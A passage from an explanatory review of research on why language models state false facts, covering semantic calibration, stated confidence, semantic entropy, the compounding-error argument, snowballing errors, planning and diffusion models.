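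Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, deal with this by measuring probability over meanings. The researchers, who work at Apple, sample 50 replies to a question at temperature 1 and group the replies that give the same answer. The share of replies in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. In terms of the model's own probabilities, it is

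semantic confidence = maxₐ Σ p(reply | question)

where the sum covers every reply that means a, and the maximum is over all possible answers a. If 35 of 50 replies say Paris in one way or another, the semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all the questions on which it has 70% confidence, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

### Why next-token training calibrates meanings

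Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a model can have this kind of calibration even though its training loss is computed on tokens and includes nothing about meanings. They consider what would happen if the calibration were missing.

Take the questions on which a model is 70% confident, and suppose that its favourite answer is right only 60% of the time. Its loss would fall if it scaled down the probability of every reply that gives the favourite answer, so that they add up to 60%, and scaled up the rest to fill the gap. The relative probabilities of different phrasings would stay the same. Only the part of the loss that depends on choosing the answer would change:

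- before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696
- after: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

The reduction in loss is small, about 0.023 per question, but it requires no new facts, so training that lowers the loss step by step should produce it. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about δ, but they don't group replies by meaning.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss. The rest of their argument assumes that a base model has already made every correction that is easy for it to learn. They support this assumption with related theorems but don't prove it.

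The researchers' argument also depends on the correction being easy to make, which is less obvious because the model writes one token at a time. To make the answer "Paris" less likely overall, the model has to adjust the probabilities of opening words such as "It's" and "The", which could lead to Paris or to another answer. It can do this only if it can estimate, before it writes anything, how often its replies will end up at Paris. That estimate depends on which answers the model tends to give, so it doesn't require the right answer. If the model can make the estimate, the researchers prove that a small addition to the network would be enough to make the correction.

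The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated on ordinary questions. Models trained in other ways, such as on preferences or rewards, may not be, because the argument depends on the cross-entropy loss. Calibration may also fail when a model reasons at length before answering, because at the start of a hard calculation the model often can't predict what answer it will reach.

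### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion weights. The questions came from four datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and factual questions chosen to be difficult for OpenAI's models (SimpleQA). Depending on the test, they prompted the models for a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, on the mathematics sets, a chain of reasoning followed by the answer.

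For math questions, software extracted the final answer from each reply. For the other questions, a separate language model reduced each reply to a short answer and judged which answers meant the same thing, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as one answer.

| Model and style of reply | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, short phrase or sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
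| Base model, chain of reasoning | No | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Post-trained model, short phrase or sentence | No | Many miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained model, chain of reasoning | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered briefly, calibration didn't depend noticeably on size. Models with a billion weights or fewer were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, although they got fewer questions right. A small model can be well calibrated despite many wrong answers if it gives those answers low probabilities. In the earlier multiple-choice results, by contrast, calibration improved with size.

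One comparison suggests that preference training is the part of post-training that most harms calibration. The researchers tested three versions of the same Mistral model with 7 billion weights: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with both instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was much worse. The theory predicts this pattern because instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but the evidence comes from a single family of models.

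Base models were underconfident when they reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but enough chains of reasoning went wrong that this answer's share of the attempts was lower than its accuracy. If a model reaches the right answer in 60 of every 100 attempts at each problem and scatters the other 40 across different wrong answers, its most common answer is always right, but its semantic confidence is only 60%. The same base models were calibrated on the same kind of problem when they had to answer immediately.

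Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They gave five Qwen2.5 base models a little extra training to predict, from the question alone, the spread of answers the original model would produce. Where this was hard to learn, the original model also tended to be poorly calibrated. Most of the hard cases involved chains of reasoning. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and reply style, all on GSM8K, so it supports the mechanism but does not prove it.

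The results also reflect how developers train language models. Image classifiers learn from a similar loss, but some are badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to developers who keep training classifiers to improve accuracy after the loss on new images starts to rise. Developers of language models watch that loss closely and stop before it rises.

### What calibration does to the usual explanation

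Next-token training tends to produce calibrated probabilities, so it doesn't by itself explain why a finished chatbot assigns too much probability to its answers. If anything, it works against that kind of overconfidence. It is a more plausible explanation for a chatbot's confident tone, because the model learned to write unhedged sentences by predicting text.

A calibrated base model can still be wrong most of the time, as with unseen birthdays. The theory also predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text, where the right answer is also the one usually found in that text. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a dataset of common human misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA, doesn't meet this condition. When most of the text repeats a myth, a model whose probabilities match what people write can still be overconfident that the myth is true.

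### Asking the model how sure it is

Users rarely sample 50 replies, but they can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. The model produces that number by predicting tokens, as it does with any other text. Nothing in the basic process requires the number to match the probability of the answer.

A common way to mark such numbers is the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some group of questions. If it says 70% each time, it averages 0.21. Saying 100% costs it 0.30 and saying 50% costs it 0.25. The best policy is to report the true chance of being right, a property that statisticians call being a proper scoring rule.

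ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score to compare 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. Some were puzzles about moving objects or long calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. With four options, someone who guesses at random and always says 25% scores 0.1875.

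Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, the best result. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all the probabilities it stated were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. It was a recent model, so newer models don't necessarily state their confidence better.

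The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, because a model that is nearly always right and reports high confidence will score close to zero. The gap between the best and worst models therefore partly reflects differences in accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its score matches that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, so that comparison is weak evidence. The contrast with models that did worse than chance despite reasonable accuracy is more convincing.

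The good models were instead underconfident on the unknowable questions. Their stated confidence was 25%, the accuracy expected from blind guessing, but they were right much more often. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question.

### Too sure on hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 slightly older models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and published their analysis plan in advance. The questions ranged from trivia to logic problems from law school entrance tests. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%.

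This average hides what psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The models were overconfident on the logic problems and consistently underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, with the smallest Llama model as the exception. People show the same pattern. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so a model's overconfidence on any test depends partly on how hard the questions are.

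Michael and colleagues created a task called LifeEval, whose difficulty they could control. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability. A guess is likely to be within 20 years for a man of 80 but unlikely to be within one year for a newborn.

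With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Models that the developers sell as reasoning models did much better than the others:

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Other chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average real probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
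| Correlation between the two | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated figures that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The guesses were about equally good, so the difference lies mostly in the stated confidence. In the extreme case of Claude Haiku 3, overconfidence rose almost exactly in step with difficulty, which means that the model's stated confidence hardly varied with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence barely changed.

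The reasoning models were also generally newer and more capable, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning alone caused the difference. It also doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning can disrupt semantic calibration, because the two studies measured different things. Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often separate attempts agree, while Michael and colleagues measured the confidence a model states after working through the problem. A model could reach different answers on different attempts and still state a reasonable confidence in each one.

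Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered in a usable form, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86. They also left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. These choices were reasonable, but they removed some replies in which models expressed doubt as a person might.

Smaller models are worse at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when prompted only for a percentage, whether their answers are right or wrong. Users therefore learn almost nothing about an answer's accuracy from the percentage.

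### Why the stated number goes wrong

A model's internal activity often contains better information about whether its answer is right than the confidence number it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found two patterns in the internal activity of several models. One tracked whether the answer was likely to be right and was well calibrated, while the other controlled the confidence the model stated. The two patterns were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common.

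*Wired for Overconfidence* reports a similar finding at the level of circuits. A small group of components in the models strongly influenced the stated confidence but was insensitive to whether the answer was correct. The paper suggests that these components may raise stated confidence by default. It studied only post-trained models, so its results don't show whether post-training created this tendency or strengthened an existing one.

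Another possibility is that models learn what a confidence statement looks like without learning when to make one. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth tested this in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), using models whose training data are public. For each question, they found ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score and the reply. They then estimated each text's influence on the stated confidence by comparing how training on that text would change the model with how training on the confidence statement would.

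In OLMo2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, texts about confidence had more influence in about 56% of the comparisons. Many of these texts were unrelated to the question and merely contained words such as "confidence". Xia and colleagues conclude that language models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

That conclusion goes further than the results support. In the 7-billion-weight version, texts about the subject had more influence in about 59% of comparisons. The balance also hardly changed when the researchers left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the method responds mainly to the question and the prompt, and explains little about why a model wrote 95% instead of 60%.

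Training can improve the confidence scores a model states. *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that developers don't normally train models to state their confidence. Its method asks the model for an answer and a confidence score, reads the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of confidence tokens, and adjusts the weights with a proper scoring rule, under which the model gets the lowest penalty by favouring the token closest to its real chance of being right. This still trains the model through its next-token probabilities, but with a target based on whether the answer was correct.

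*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* describes a method for correcting a model's stated confidence while it answers. Software reads the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, then adjusts the network's activity until the stated confidence matches that estimate. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to the network's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

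### Detecting guesses by asking again

Repeated sampling offers a way to spot a guess without trusting either the tone or the stated number. The method called semantic entropy, which gave its name to the 2024 paper with the sotorasib example, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of samples that give the answer a. For the chemist's birthday, one date has a share of 0.3, another has 0.2, and five others have 0.1 each, so the entropy is 1.83. The entropy would be 0 if all ten replies gave the same date, even in different words, and 2.30 if they gave ten different dates. A developer could have the software withhold an answer or add a warning when the entropy is above some threshold.

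This catches errors that come from guessing, since guesses tend to vary, but it misses errors that the model repeats. If a chatbot gives the same wrong date in all ten replies because a popular website had it wrong, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten gave the correct date. Preference training may make the problem worse. Where it makes a model overconfident in the sense Nakkiran and colleagues measured, wrong answers will agree with one another more often than they should.

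Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) give examples of such errors in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They tested two models from different families on 100 TriviaQA questions and compared each answer with three additional ones. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers repeated the mistake. The other made eight errors, and in two of them all three did. Agreement between samples was worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement and 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence.

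Seventeen errors are too few to show how common unanimous mistakes are, and three extra samples give only a crude measure of agreement. The high AUROCs do not rule out overconfidence. A model that assigns 99% confidence to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones separates them perfectly, although both numbers may be too high. Meyer and colleagues also asked again for confidence ratings of the same fixed answers, using equivalent wording. Under a rule that accepts only answers rated at 80% or more, the new wording changed the decision for 4% to 9% of answers.

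Another drawback is that ten samples take roughly ten times as much computing as one, and open-ended questions need a further program to judge which answers mean the same thing. An ordinary chat therefore shows a single reply, and the reader has to judge it.

### What readers make of the tone

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more likely people were to trust it, even when its information was badly wrong (described in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They think conversation weakens people's usual suspicion that machines lack intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that a reply to someone's exact question seems tailored to them. Offering users a way to verify the information made them more sceptical.

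*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warm tone made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Fact-checking tools were available, but whether people used them depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others never checking. Both studies show that readers respond to the style of an answer as well as its content. Neither isolates the effect of a flat declarative sentence, because warmth and chattiness aren't the same as certainty.

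In the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people who spoke confidently were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in those who had hedged held up better. This loss of credibility depends on someone finding the error, which is unlikely when a user never checks the model's answer.

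## What producing text one token at a time explains

An autoregressive model can't change a token it has already written. If it writes that a chemist was born in Lyon, the word "Lyon" stays in the context and influences the rest of the answer, whether or not the chemist was born there. Some critics think that this way of writing is the main reason language models make errors, and that errors must become more likely as answers get longer.

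### The compounding-error argument

The best-known form of the argument comes from Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, was then Meta's chief AI scientist. The slides picture all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, in which only some branches are correct answers. Each new token has some probability, e, of leaving the correct branches. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

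P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) has a 37% chance of being correct. Other values give:

| Error rate per token (e) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He repeated this at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he still considers large language models essentially a dead end, and that his new company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to develop systems that learn from images, video and other data as well as text.

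The arithmetic is correct, but it can also support a more optimistic conclusion. For a 1,000-token answer, cutting e from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can complete before its chance of success falls to some level s:

number of steps = ln s / ln(1 − e)

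With s at 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. Improving single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore makes the achievable task about ten times as long. The formula gives a maximum task length for a particular model, but not for autoregressive models in general unless something stops the error rate e from falling.

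### What the formula assumes

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula: every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun granted in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

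The error rate varies between tokens. If a model gets the date in "She was born on 3 March" right 70% of the time, the whole statement is right about 70% of the time, however many tokens the sentence takes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a few "key" tokens from the rest, and cites a study in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context.

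Even if only some tokens are risky, a long answer can still be likely to contain an error. A biography that contains 50 facts, each with a 98% chance of being right, is free of errors only 36% of the time. The effect of length depends on whether the number of risky tokens grows in proportion to it. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number grows more slowly and may even stop growing, but they haven't measured this directly. Slower growth seems plausible for a long explanation that keeps returning to the same few facts, but not for a list of dates.

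Errors also tend to cluster, which changes how many answers contain errors even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each and makes 100 errors in total. If the errors are scattered independently, about 37 answers contain none. If they come in groups of ten, with each group in a different answer, 90 answers contain none and the other ten contain ten errors each.

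The most important assumption in LeCun's formula is that a model never recovers from an error. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a 1% chance at each later step of getting back on track. After 1,000 steps, it has about a 91% chance of being on track, compared with 37% if it could never recover, and the 91% hardly changes if the task gets longer. Miranda proposes testing whether a formula that allows recovery fits real systems better than LeCun's, but reports no results. Recovery leaves the error in the text, so it helps more when the user needs a correct final answer than when every sentence has to be true.

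### Errors that cause more errors

Training is one reason errors depend on each other. During pretraining, the model always continues from real text, a method called teacher forcing. In use, it continues from its own output, which may contain mistakes of a kind that was rare in training. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that it can lead to a cascade of errors.

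Sinha and colleagues measured such an effect with a task that needs no outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

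The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors don't explain the drop. To find the cause, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the earlier answers. Using larger models didn't solve the problem.

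Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token training causes this effect, because a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The experiment supports this fairly well, since the researchers changed the errors in the context and kept the task the same. It also suggests that LeCun's formula is too optimistic for these models, because the formula assumes a constant error rate and theirs rose with each mistake.

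### Answering first and explaining afterwards

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues found a related problem in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a series of flights connected two cities.

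ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and many of these answers were wrong and followed by a false explanation. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. That product is 9685, and when asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered that it wasn't. Across the three sets of questions, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims in a new conversation, and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

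A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, and checking whether a large number is prime takes many steps. A model that begins its answer with "Yes" or "No" has to choose before it can write any of those steps down. Once it has wrongly written "No", a false reason why the number isn't prime is a much more natural continuation than a proof that it is, an effect Zhang and colleagues call snowballing.

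The study's design may exaggerate the models' knowledge. The right answer was "Yes" to every question about primes and "No" to every question in the other two sets. GPT-4's average accuracy was 16.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it was biased towards the wrong answer. Every claim the researchers asked the models to check was false, so a tendency to answer "no" would look like recognizing the error. Still, the study is good evidence that a false statement in an answer doesn't always reflect missing knowledge.

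Left-to-right writing contributes to these errors because the first word stays in place once it is written. But the crucial error is in the first token, and a reply of just "No" would have been equally wrong, so these errors don't build up gradually in the way LeCun's formula suggests. Models also answer before explaining partly because they learn from people's writing, and people often answer a question before explaining why.

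### When training fails to teach the right token

LeCun's argument concerns a model that predicts most tokens well but occasionally gets one wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish this from cases where teacher forcing prevents the model from learning to predict a crucial token at all.

Their example is a route-finding task. Five roads lead out of a town, and each passes through several villages before it ends. The prompt lists every stretch of road between neighbouring places in random order, then gives the starting town and the last village on one of the roads. The model has to write out the route between them. The easy method is to work backwards from the destination, because only one road leads there.

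Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small models on up to 200,000 of these maps and tested them on new maps of the same shape. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new maps they found the right route only about as often as they would by choosing a road at random, which is 20% of the time with five roads. Mamba, a non-transformer network design, failed in the same way.

Teacher forcing explains the failure. When the model learns to predict the third village, the correct second village is already in its context, so it only has to find the stretch of road that starts there and copy the other end. This shortcut works for every village except the first, which depends on where the road ends. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later villages no longer help it learn to trace a route, and the first village alone gives it too little to learn from.

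The researchers checked this by supplying a random first village. The models nearly always followed that road to its end, even though it usually led to the wrong place. When the researchers trained models to write the route backwards, from the destination to the town, even small models trained from scratch learned the task. Hiding the earlier villages during training, so that models couldn't use the shortcut, worked on some of the easier maps. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) found that models trained with an objective not tied to left-to-right order solved the task reliably.

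A program wrapped around such a model could recover a plan for this task by rejecting any route that ended in the wrong place. With five roads, it would need only about five attempts on average. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no such program could work because the model never learned a plan, which is too strong for this task. But if a task required many such choices in a row, the number of attempts would quickly become impractical.

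*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) explains that the path-star task is a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn anything. It is less clear how often this failure occurs in ordinary language. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it could make models write stories with contrived endings, but they say this would be hard to test. Like the difficulty of recalling facts in reverse, the failure depends on token order during training, and a model can't make up for what it didn't learn by writing carefully afterwards.

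### What written reasoning changes

A model that reasons before answering still writes one token at a time, but the answer no longer has to come first. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their questions, the models answered every question about senators correctly. Their error rates fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights.

Reasoning helps because the model can use each intermediate result in the next step, so it can do a much longer calculation than it could for a single token. In the route-finding task, a model could write the route backwards while reasoning and then copy it out in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work showing that some tasks with many steps become learnable by next-token prediction when the training text includes the intermediate steps.

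Reasoning also gives the model a chance to correct itself. It can't delete a wrong step, but it can write that the step was wrong and try another approach before giving the answer. It doesn't always do this. Of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong after reasoning step by step, about 95% included a snowballed error. In one example, ChatGPT listed three possible flights from a city that had only two, then continued its reasoning with the flight that didn't exist.

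Later models did much better. In the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete even four steps in a single turn without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. Sinha and colleagues report over 2,100 steps for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and found that recent reasoning models weren't affected by earlier mistakes in the context. All of these models, which newer ones have since replaced, wrote from left to right, so the improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that writing this way imposes a fixed limit.

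Written reasoning helps less when the model lacks a fact. A model can work out step by step whether a number is prime, but if its weights don't contain a stranger's birthday, more steps won't reveal it.

### Whether a model looks ahead

Rhyming poetry is a good way to test whether a model that writes one token at a time can take later words into account, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead up to it.

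Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could produce a different line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had therefore influenced the earlier words of the line as well as the last one.

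In a random sample of 25 poems, activating features for a new word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that both causes it to produce a later word and shapes the text leading up to that word. It isn't enough for researchers to be able to predict the later word from the model's activity.

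A simple test of planning requires a model to look only a short way ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the noun that follows. The largest model tested usually chose "an" when the noun was "accountant" or another word that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off features for the planned noun made the larger models choose "an" less often, and strengthening those features helped where the models had failed. Next-token training can teach this kind of planning because anticipating "accountant" lowers the loss on "an".

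The evidence for longer plans is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They changed the rhyme in each model's second line by altering the model's activity at the end of the first.

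This result alone doesn't establish planning, because a model that chooses its rhyme at the last moment would also choose a different one if the alteration makes the rest of the network process "wing" more like "light". In a second, more convincing test, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete the line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line had already made that rhyme more likely.

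Model size may explain some of the disagreement. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), simple classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, but in models with 8 billion weights or fewer, the line break had no clear advantage over later positions. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion weights. One test replaced all of a model's activity there with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not as a refutation.

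At least some models prepare for words they haven't written yet. This can make an answer more coherent, but doesn't ensure that the answer is true, because a model could prepare for a wrong name just as it prepares for a rhyme.

### Diffusion models as a test

If writing left to right were the main cause of false statements, models that don't write that way should make fewer of them. Researchers can test this with diffusion language models, which make repeated passes over a text and can fill in a later word before an earlier one.

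In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) compared two diffusion models with autoregressive models of similar size. They paired LLaDA-8B with Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar design, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights Dream's training started from. The tests covered short factual questions, longer factual answers and questions about things that don't exist.

| Result | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
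|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate on short questions | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Short questions answered correctly | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy of claims in long answers | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Failure to reject questions about invented things | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse on every measure in the table. The long answers matter most for LeCun's argument, because short answers have few tokens in which errors could compound. In the long answers too, a larger share of the diffusion models' claims were inaccurate. One would expect this if many errors come from missing or poorly stored facts. The theorem about rare facts applies to any model fitted to text, whatever order it writes in.

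But the diffusion models in this study couldn't make full use of their flexibility. They couldn't change a token once they had filled it in, so an early mistake could still affect everything around it. LLaDA also filled in most of its text from left to right. Dream's order was less sequential, and its long answers improved with more passes, while LLaDA's didn't.

Diffusion also introduced new problems. Sometimes a model filled in a stray number or programming term near the end of a passage, then produced text that led up to it instead of answering the original question. People who examined 200 of the faulty outputs found this error in 38% of LLaDA's and 58% of Dream's.

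The model pairs aren't perfectly matched. According to Bertolani and colleagues, LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. LLaDA may therefore have learned fewer facts, regardless of the order in which it generates text. Dream and Qwen2.5 are a better match because Dream started from Qwen's weights. Their hallucination rates differ by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for the other pair. But Dream's further training on 580 billion tokens may have degraded some of the knowledge it started with.

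Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained both kinds of model on the same text, which removes the problem of unequal data. But the models were tiny and the text was children's stories, so the study couldn't measure factual accuracy.

Guo and Tan's results count against the claim that left-to-right writing causes most factual errors, but they don't settle the question. All four models are small base models that got most of the short questions wrong, and diffusion methods are still developing. Guo and Tan didn't test newer methods that let a diffusion model revise tokens it has already produced.

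The order of writing has a much clearer effect on some other tasks. Bertolani and colleagues found that Dream solved 75% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B, although Dream scored slightly lower on a broad test of knowledge (71.7% against 74.8%). Each number in a Sudoku constrains many others, so it helps to fill in the easiest squares first, whereas a question about someone's birthday has no easier part to start with.

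### Long proofs and automatic checking

In his 2024 slides, LeCun listed mathematics among the things autoregressive language models are not good at. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that settled a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

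AI systems can produce long, correct arguments even if some of the steps they try are wrong. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is practically zero. If a checker immediately rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, it needs two attempts per step on average, or about 2,000 in total. Finding a real proof is harder than this, because a valid step may not help reach the conclusion, but the checker keeps invalid steps out of the finished proof.

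Lean can check each step of a formal proof because the rules of the proof determine whether the step is valid, but checking whether a chemist was born on 3 March requires a record outside the proof.

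## How later training, grading and web search change the error rate

A chatbot that has no record of a chemist's birthday can avoid a false answer by declining to answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when researchers asked about Michael Batkin in a chat. Post-training can teach a model to decline or to guess, depending on which examples developers train it on and what they reward.

### Training on facts the model doesn't have

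Instruction tuning trains a model on questions paired with good answers. Suppose one question asks for the chemist's birthday, and the person who wrote the answer looked it up. If the date isn't already in the model's weights, the model can lower its loss by memorising it. It may also learn, more generally, to give a specific date when asked about an unfamiliar person.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-M, a Google base model, and questions built from Wikidata. They put each question to the model many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never got it right, and sorted the others by how reliably the model answered them correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size that contained different proportions of unknown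 facts.

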